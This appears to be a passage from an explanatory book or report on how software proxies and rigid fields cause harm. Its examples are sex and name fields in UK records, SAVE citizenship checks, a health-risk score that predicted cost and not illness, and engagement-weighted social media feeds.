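Philip Leith, one of their early critics, looks back in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010) on a critique he published in the 1980s. He argues that judges interpret legislation in a social context that if-then rules leave out, and that researchers in the field concentrated on the machine and understood little about its users. Many researchers promised cheap legal advice for everyone, but according to Leith, the idea of selling such systems to the public soon faded, partly because of worries about liability. He is hardly neutral, and he concedes that his original critique was strident and that Sergot rejected most or all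 of it.

The program was never a public service, so the disclaimer is a fair answer to anyone who treats it as a failed one, but it is a less convincing defence of the method. The same article recommends the approach for "a potentially large class of applications", including bank charges and airline refunds, and the group had demonstrated the program to Home Office officials in January 1984. A bank that adopted the method would also have had to consider what its customers could be expected to know.

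### Two sexes that never change

A form or database can exclude someone even if it is much simpler than the nationality program. If a form requires a permanent address, someone who sleeps on friends' sofas can only give up or enter an address where they may never see the reply. The residency match had a similar problem when couples began to apply, because it allowed each applicant only one list.

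Programs that record sex have usually assumed that there are two sexes and that nobody changes from one to the other. Eden (2023), in *Some thoughts on "Hacking the Cis-tem"*, points out that when computer memory came in tens of kilobytes, it made sense to store male as 0 and female as 1. Limited memory explains why there were only two values, but not why the value had to be permanent, because changing a 0 to a 1 takes no extra memory.

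Hicks (2019), in *Hacking the Cis-tem*, uses government files to trace how Britain's Ministry of Pensions treated transgender people as it moved over 30 million accounts onto computers. From the 1950s, hundreds wrote to ask for a correction to their National Insurance cards. Workers had to show the card to employers, so a man whose card gave a woman's name and sex could find it very hard to get a job. Officials approved some requests after witnesses, usually including a doctor, had vouched for the applicant. As a matter of policy, they kept up the fiction that nobody changed sex and that the original birth record had been wrong.

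In the 1970s the ministry stopped making these corrections. It explained in its standard letter that employers no longer needed to see the card and that, with some exceptions, men and women now paid contributions at the same rates. In an internal memo it gave another reason, that a new card might encourage a trans woman to think she was entitled to a woman's benefits. Meanwhile the ministry marked the computer account of every transgender person it knew about. The mark made the account fail a "compatibility check", which diverted it from normal processing to staff in a special section.

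Hicks concludes that this arrangement made delayed or refused benefits more likely, but gives no figures. It may also have had a kinder purpose, since the ministry considered these files sensitive and kept them from junior staff. Hicks's best evidence against the ministry is that officials had already written instructions for "run of the mill" cases. They could have programmed those instructions into the computer, so the cases were not too unusual to automate. These officials knew about transgender users and chose to treat them as exceptions, unlike a designer who has never thought about them.

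A more recent case shows how a rejected entry can lead to worse medical care. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *'The computer won't do that'* (2024) examined the records that NHS family doctors use. If a trans man whose record says "female" asks his surgery to address him as "Mr", staff may tell him that the system can't do it because titles are tied to sex. Changing the sex on his record requires a new NHS number and a new record with no link to the old one. His doctor then has to transfer the relevant information, and test results or vaccination records can get lost. The system also uses the new entry to decide which screenings to offer, so a man who still has a cervix may not be invited for cervical screening.

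The institute interviewed too few patients to estimate how often people miss a screening or lose records. But the procedure itself creates the risk, because one entry determines both how the NHS addresses patients and which organs it assumes they have.

### One name for all purposes

Names cause trouble because countries record them differently. The machine-readable lines in an ordinary passport have room for only 39 characters of a name, so long names get cut short. A Dutch woman who uses her husband's surname may have a passport that gives her maiden name followed by "spouse of" and her married name, while the chip and the machine-readable lines contain only her maiden name. According to the Independent Monitoring Authority (2023), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, the Home Office issues digital immigration status in the name from the chip. To add her married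 name, the woman has to make a separate request afterwards.

The Home Office had plenty of warning. The campaign group the3million (2025) recalls asking officials in April 2018, while they were still designing the scheme, what would happen to people whose names did not match their passports. It gave Dutch married women as one example.

Dual citizens have a similar problem with British passports. The Connexion's *Travelling from France to UK* includes a reader's account of a woman who had trouble renewing her British passport. It had her married name and her French one had her maiden name, and the passport office would not accept the difference. The reader had asked for her own French passport to include her married name after the word "épouse" (wife), hoping to avoid the same trouble. A mismatch can also matter at the airport. Airlines now have to confirm a passenger's eligibility before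 boarding, and digital checks leave little room for discretion, according to a 2026 commentary published by EIN, an immigration law website.

In March 2026 a minister defended the "one name for all official purposes" policy in a written answer (Home Office, *Immigration*, 2026), saying that it protects passport security and helps staff confirm who an applicant is. This is a serious reason, since a person with passports in two names could use them to pass as two people. But the woman who had trouble renewing had a French passport and a British passport, each of which followed the issuing country's normal practice. A record linking both names to one person would arguably make fraud harder than a rule that hides one of them does.

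### Citizens who were not born citizens

In November 2025 a federal system called SAVE flagged 74 registered voters in Boone County, Missouri, as potential noncitizens. ProPublica's *Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that more than half were citizens, including one who had registered at his own naturalization ceremony with help from a member of the county clerk's staff. SAVE had mostly checked whether immigrants qualified for public benefits until the Trump administration expanded it so that states could check their voters in bulk. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that the Department of Homeland Security had rushed the expanded system into use.

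According to PolitiFact, SAVE doesn't always show that someone has become a citizen. The Imperial College programmers had caught a similar mistake with abandoned babies, where missing information counted against the child. A SAVE flag is meant to lead to further checks and is not a final decision, but flagged citizens still have to prove their status again.

Such a system can look very accurate in tests. Suppose a county has 100,000 voters, of whom 5,000 are naturalized citizens and 30 are not citizens. The system flags all 30, but it also flags 50 of the naturalized citizens, or 1 percent, because their records are out of date. It classifies 99.95 percent of voters correctly, but 50 of the 80 people it flags are citizens, all of them naturalized.

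| Who is in a test of 1,000 voters (invented) | Expected errors | Chance of finding no errors |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 0.5 | About 61% |
| Citizens by birth only | 0 | 100% |
| Naturalized citizens only | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

Designers who try out a system on themselves and their colleagues may in effect be running the second test. If everyone on the team has been a citizen since birth, adding more colleagues like them will never reveal the error. The same is true of a name form tested only by people with one first name and one surname. Designers can use stakeholder analysis to look for missing groups in advance, but the3million's experience suggests that hearing about a problem early does not guarantee a solution.

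### What it costs to accept more answers

An organisation can easily lengthen its own name field, but exchanging records with others is harder, because a 60-character name still has to fit into 39 characters on the passport. Free text lets people describe themselves accurately, but software can't easily use it to select people to invite for screening, and two clerks may write the same thing differently.

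The NHS could instead have separate entries for a patient's title, gender and relevant organs. The trans man could then be called "Mr" and still be invited to the right screening, but the NHS would hold more sensitive information about him, and more staff might see it. Hicks found that the pensions ministry, for example, had shared its lists of transgender people with government medical officers, who were eager to use them for research.

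Human review is the usual answer for cases that no field can cover, but doing it well takes a lot of work. The passport office's instructions on foreign documents, the Home Office's *Names* (2024), ran to 51 pages and included exceptions for applicants whose other country does not allow a change of name or would be dangerous for them to visit. The office has separate instructions on uncommon names, and since an August 2026 update to HM Passport Office's *Names* (2026), examiners have had to send a letter to anyone who gets a passport with only one name.

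Reviewers also make mistakes. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the accuracy of SAVE's manual checks fell from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025, and that the department lowered its target from 99 to 97 percent. Even a correct decision may not help for long if the reviewer leaves the record unchanged. At the pensions ministry, the mark on a transgender person's account sent every new query back to the special section.

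## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers use existing insurance records to rank patients, often to choose people for "high-risk care management". These programs give patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so that someone keeps track of their treatment. Because the programs are expensive, health systems rely on commercial software to pick out candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

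In October 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one of the most widely used health-risk tools understated how ill Black patients were. The team had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later medical records, and knew what the developer had trained the software to predict, whereas outsiders usually have to infer how a commercial algorithm works from its results. The article did not name the product, but New York regulators identified it within days as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sold to hospitals, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

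### How the score picked patients

Ideally, a hospital would enroll the patients who would benefit most from the program. To find them, it would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the extra help, a comparison like the one the UK liver scheme attempts. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and developers then used cost as a proxy for need.

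The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, which gave age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The label, or the outcome the model was trained to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The risk score the hospital received was therefore a forecast of that spending.

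The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrollment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent information from the patient's records to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider the program.

### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and his colleagues studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. They compared each patient's score with the patient's health in the year the score was supposed to predict. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, but also used laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

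Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30 percent difference in death rates.

Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker than white patients, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. A head count that ignored this difference would not have revealed the problem. It might even have suggested that the score favored Black patients, who made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cut-off.

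To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated a program in which Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. They compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the gap in illness at the cut-off closed. Black patients' share of those the hospital would automatically select for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

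That estimate is widely quoted, but a real program would probably not reach it. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. It also replaced white patients only with Black ones, whereas a ranking by illness would also admit some very sick white patients with low scores. The gap of about one condition at equal scores is a more direct measure of the bias.

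### Accurate about cost, unfair about need

The software predicted cost, as its developer had trained it to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone auditing the software by comparing its forecasts with actual spending would have found almost no racial difference.

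A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. The health-risk score was roughly calibrated across Black and white patients for spending, but not for illness. It could have been calibrated for both only if equally ill Black and white patients had cost about the same, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

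The researchers give several likely reasons for the gap. Even with insurance, a patient may have no transport to a clinic, or may be unable to leave a job or children for an appointment. Patients may also distrust doctors, or doctors may treat them differently because of their race. Black patients' spending also differed in kind, with lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure.

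An invented example with three patients shows why better forecasting would not help. Suppose full treatment for one chronic condition costs $2,000 a year, and the program has two places. Helen and Gloria are equally ill, but Gloria can't get time off work and receives only half the care she needs.

| Patient (invented) | Chronic conditions | Share of needed care received | Spending next year | Place by spending | Place by illness |
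|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 4 | All | $8,000 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Joan | 3 | All | $6,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Gloria | 4 | Half | $4,000 | 3 | Joint 1 |

Even if the software predicts all three bills to the dollar, Helen and Joan get the places. Gloria would need six conditions to tie with Joan, who has three. Gloria's difficulty in getting care lowers her score, even though it is a good reason to give her a nurse who can arrange that care.

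The example does not depend on Gloria's race. A white patient living two hours from a clinic would lose out in the same way. The study found a racial gap because, on average, Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, so removing race from the inputs could not have prevented the gap.

### The same software with a different label

The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data. They used the same method for each and again left out race, but changed the label. The first model predicted total costs, as the commercial software did. The second predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent.

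| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences in accuracy were only a few percentage points. The Black share of the top group, however, nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who compared the models on accuracy alone could easily have thought the choice of label didn't matter.

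Doctors had the final say over most enrollments, but they did little to correct the score. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

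After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the software's data and training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers described this as a first step and said they would keep working with the developer, unpaid, hoping to include improvements in a future version.

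### How a label defines need

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, and they have a vocabulary for what went wrong here. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply it to software in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is the thing one wants to measure, such as socioeconomic status or need for care. Operationalizing it means choosing something observable to stand in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements capture the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree.

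"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects. The health-risk score does well on the easiest, face validity, which means that its results look plausible: very sick people usually do cost more. It does worse on content validity, which concerns whether a measure includes what belongs to the construct and nothing else, because spending reflects a patient's access to care as well as their health.

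Discriminant validity requires that a measure not capture some other construct by accident. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the score fails here, partly because only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since Black patients were an even smaller share of the sample. They make a stronger case under predictive validity, pointing out that Black and white patients with similar scores differed in health.

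Their warning about convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same construct, also applies to how the industry checked its products. A measure can agree closely with others that share its flaw. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used risk tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Such a comparison could rank the tools without testing whether cost was a good measure of need.

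In practice, the label determined which patients the hospital counted as needing help. In the data, a patient who went without treatment looked like one who did not need it, and adding millions of similar records would only have reinforced the model's error.

The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It treats mild and severe conditions alike, and it can miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the study's main measure would understate the gap. None of these labels shows who would gain most from the program, because a very ill patient may have problems that a nurse's phone calls cannot fix.

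The score caused harm without anyone gaming it. Users of MIT's time-shared computer learned to restart their programs to get ahead, but patients had no comparable trick, and most had presumably never heard of the score. Optimizing harder for a proxy can cause harm of its own, but this score was already unfair to Black patients when the hospital first used it. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, the bias was preexisting, because unequal access to care came before the software, and the developer built it in by choosing cost as the label.

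### Is cost a legitimate target for an insurer?

UnitedHealth Group replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, which doctors could then address. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable. One purpose of the programs is to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills might offer the largest savings. The hospital in the study also bore some of the financial risk of its patients' care under its contracts. Cost was convenient as well. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that many data sets include it and that it needs no cleaning.

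An insurer has to forecast spending to set premiums and keep enough money in reserve. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts those uses of a cost forecast but says that predicted spending alone may be the wrong criterion for finding people who would benefit from more care.

Even on purely financial grounds, the defense is also weaker than it looks. A hospital saves money only on costs that the program can prevent, and a patient on an expensive drug for life may offer no savings at all. According to the researchers, the evidence shows that these programs work mainly by preventing emergencies and that they raise spending on other things, such as primary care. A manager interested only in savings would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs, which would also have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 percent.

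Some conflict would remain, because the model trained on illness captured less of the hospital's spending than either cost model. A hospital could openly put savings first, and patients and regulators could then dispute that policy. But this software's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, and a doctor who received a high "risk" score had little reason to read it as a forecast of costs.

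### Audits and regulation since 2019

The study covers one hospital's patients and the software as it was between 2013 and 2015, so it can't show how Impact Pro or its competitors perform now. The researchers thought the problem was common in the industry because so many tools predicted cost.

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a later study by Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), tested three common models that predict whether a patient will return to the hospital within a month. It used 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. Readmission could have a similar weakness, since a patient has to reach a hospital to be counted.

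Other work suggests that ignoring race does not necessarily make a model fair. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared versions of a risk model with and without race. The model relied partly on family history, which was recorded less completely for some racial groups than for others. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised Black participants' share of the half rated higher-risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent.

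Two recent proposals deal directly with the choice of label. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software before hospitals use it, requires a check on whether scores match clinical need, using a measure of need that is independent of the label. The accompanying program warns auditors who use the label itself. An audit of Impact Pro that compared predicted with actual spending would have triggered this warning. If no independent measure exists, the framework treats the result as information only.

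*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than an unacceptable one, such as race. If it doesn't, Coston argues, developers should reconsider the prediction task instead of adjusting the model. The test depends on someone listing the outcomes correctly. The health-risk score would probably pass if its developer listed high spending as acceptable and race as unacceptable, because it predicted spending very well. An auditor would have to list spending as the unacceptable outcome to expose the problem, and would therefore already have to doubt that spending was a good measure of illness.

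Regulators reacted quickly at first. On October 25, 2019, New York's insurance regulator and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", as quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. That December, two US senators asked federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*. In July 2024, New York told insurers to test their AI systems for bias and look for less biased alternatives, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The 2024 instructions concerned underwriting and pricing, but Impact Pro's scores helped hospitals choose patients for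 extra care.

The main federal response is a 2024 Department of Health and Human Services rule that prohibits hospitals and insurers receiving federal health funding from discriminating through the tools they use in patient care. The department cited the Obermeyer study when it explained the rule in the Federal Register (2024), and some members of the public had complained about algorithms that use past spending to predict need. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination they pose.

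This duty to look for risky tools is poorly suited to the health-risk score. The department decided not to require hospitals to find every tool that uses indirect measures of race, because there are too many possible measures. The score's inputs included age and sex, so a hospital would still have had to identify it. But the department said that age often has a sound clinical purpose and may need little further action, so a hospital could justify that input and never examine the label. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, and a hospital that should know a tool could discriminate is expected to seek more information about it.

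The department's advice to hospitals has the same gap. The examples in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2025) include a kidney formula that adjusts for race and a device that overestimates blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, but no score trained on cost. One test it suggests is checking whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race. Impact Pro would have passed this test because race was not an input.

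It is uncertain how actively the department will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that the department had reorganized and removed several compliance resources from its website. That October, a federal court struck down parts of the rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The department confirmed in the Federal Register in June 2026 that the other provisions remain in force.

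Hospitals may also find it harder to learn how a tool works. When the department wrote the 2024 rule, it expected hospitals to rely on a separate requirement that medical software vendors disclose information about their tools, including the training data. The department's health technology office, ASTP/ONC, proposes in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to drop these disclosures, called "model cards", along with more than half of its certification criteria, to reduce costs for developers and health care providers. Without the cards, a hospital that wanted to know what a risk score really predicts might have to rely on what the vendor chose to disclose.

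## Feeds and chatbots tuned to users' reactions

Patients could do little to influence the health-risk score, but social media users supply new data every time they like a post, reply to it or linger over it. Their reactions affect what they see next. Chatbot developers also train their systems on people's reactions. In both cases the reaction is a proxy for something else, such as whether a person was glad to have read a post or got good advice.

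### Predict, weight, add and sort

People post far more than anyone can read. Twitter users wrote about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review of such systems. The software therefore starts by picking a few hundred candidate posts for each user, quickly and roughly. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it or share it, mainly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

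score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(angry reaction) + w₃ × P(long comment) + …

After sorting, the algorithm makes smaller adjustments, such as keeping one author from filling the whole screen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that the probabilities come from data, but engineers choose the weights by hand.

In the invented example below, a like has a weight of 1 and a long comment a weight of 30. Only the weight of an "angry" reaction changes.

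| Post (invented) | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Chance of a long comment | Score if "angry" counts 5 | Score if "angry" counts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's wedding photo | 40% | 0% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Attack on a politician | 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The attack ranks above the wedding photo when the weight is 5 and below it when the weight is 0. The order changes at 3.75. A better prediction model would not help anyone decide whether to set the weight above or below that point, because the predictions are the same in both cases. The weight on comments matters even more, since one extra percentage point in the chance of a long comment adds 0.30 to a post's score, as much as 30 extra points in the chance of a like.

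Companies rank posts by engagement, meaning reactions of this kind, because they can measure it for every post they show. A company may care more about whether a user will still be using the service next year, but it can't trace that back to a single post. So it picks a proxy, and sometimes has to replace it. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Uploaders responded with misleading and often sexualised preview images, and YouTube switched to ranking videos by how long people were likely to watch.

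### Facebook's points

The weights in the example come from Facebook. In 2017 the company began counting an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Choosing an emoji took an extra step, so Facebook treated it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression, Nieman Lab (2021) reports. One employee warned at the time that the change could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones.

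In January 2018, Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that its feed would give priority to posts that sparked conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". Internally, Facebook measured these interactions with a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or share earned 30. According to the definition quoted by CNN, "significant" meant containing at least five different "tokens", roughly words, or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. The definition did not take tone into account, so a five-word insult could qualify just as a friendly comment could.

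Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a long comment from a stranger still earned nine points. The multipliers favoured friends and family even where strangers drew more reactions, which worked against maximising engagement alone.

Facebook publicly justified the change as good for users' well-being. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second reason, found in internal documents. Comments, likes and shares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

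By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and in tests the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. Staff concluded that weighting shared material so heavily was making angry people more prominent.

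The strongest evidence that the weights changed what people wrote comes from publishers and political parties. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that in the end "you use what works".

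All of these people had something to gain by blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a party that has become more hostile has reason to blame an algorithm rather than its strategists. Facebook's spokesman pointed out, correctly, that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and Facebook's own researchers believed them.

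*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report, made the emoji weights famous. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. That is a fair point about the site as a whole, but the site-wide ratio is a poor guide to political posts, where angry reactions are much more common than under wedding photos. In the invented example, angry reactions supply half of the attack's score.

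Facebook later set the weight of "angry" to zero. In spring 2020 it also removed a bonus for posts likely to spread through long chains of shares, but only for civic and health topics and in a few countries. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed applying the change more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score, so the proxy took priority over a change that the company's own staff thought would help users.

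From 2021 Facebook moved away from news and politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked reactions to the pages of 40 news organisations and 21 other pages. Reactions to news fell by 78 percent over those years, while reactions to the other pages rose. Low-quality news sources lost the most. When Facebook reversed the policy in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for the low-quality sources.

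### Tests on Twitter and X

Facebook's documents can't show how its users would have felt with a different ranking. Several research teams have since tested how ranking affects users' feelings on Twitter (now X), mostly without the company's help.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

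The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological list varied. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| What participants reported | Ranked list compared with chronological list |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
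| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows are the most useful. The comparison accounted for whom users followed, which can reflect a liking for angry tweets, and the ranking still picked angrier tweets from those available. It also picked political tweets that users wanted less. For tweets in general, users slightly preferred the ranked list, which supports a modest version of the companies' case.

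*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed people's feeds for a week, whereas Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets. A browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded and sent it to a server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. On average, about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention was hostile by this definition.

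The study ran in summer 2024, during the American presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants saw hostile posts much further down their feeds for seven days, while others saw extra ones. Each group had its own control group, whose posts stayed in their usual order. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

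Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American public opinion. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey taken afterwards.

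Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X, and suggest that a platform could rank hostile posts lower with little downside. That suggestion seems premature, because people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 percent of posts instead of 4.96 percent, and reshared 0.46 percent instead of 0.74 percent. The study was too small to rule out chance, but losing a sixth of its likes would matter to a company.

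In a larger experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and took more conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. According to the researchers, this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off. Neither change significantly affected hostility between the parties.

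This complicates the use of a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that if ranking changes whom people follow, a chronological feed in 2023 already contained some of ranking's effects. The same influence on follows may also help explain why large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes when users were switched to a chronological feed.

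TikTok gives users much less control over what they see. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 tests on the platform with dummy accounts that had first watched either Democratic or Republican videos. The two kinds of account received systematically different partisan material across more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Dummy accounts allow a controlled comparison, but they have no preferences, so these tests can't show whether real viewers got what they wanted.

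### Is engagement evidence of what people want?

Economists have long trusted what people do more than what they say. People can easily say they want thoughtful journalism, and they may choose survey answers that make them look good. Platforms also have far more data on behaviour, since they can record a reaction to every post but can survey only a few users about a few posts. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. If the feed mostly annoyed them, at least some would probably leave.

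Polling shows the same split between heavy users and everybody else. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38 percent. Perhaps heavy users know better what ranking does for them. Ranking may also suit their habits best, because people who dislike it use social media less.

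The evidence against ranking by engagement is strongest for reactions people have when provoked. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and had a language model identify the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The posts tended to match the users' values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.) But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

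The researchers suspect that replies lead the system to show users more of what they object to. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they wanted to argue with. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so replying to object to a post may bring the user more posts like it.

This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The study recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8 percent of the reactions, or about 65, were replies. It was also observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs direct testing. X may have changed since they collected the data in 2024. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, X's former head of product Nikita Bier said the site had since cut recommendations of anger-provoking posts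 by an order of magnitude.

Facebook knew well before 2018 that reactions did not capture everything people wanted to see. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Facebook, 2016) describes asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars, because people might want to see a story near the top of their feed even if they would not click on it, like it or comment on it. News of a death in a friend's family is one example.

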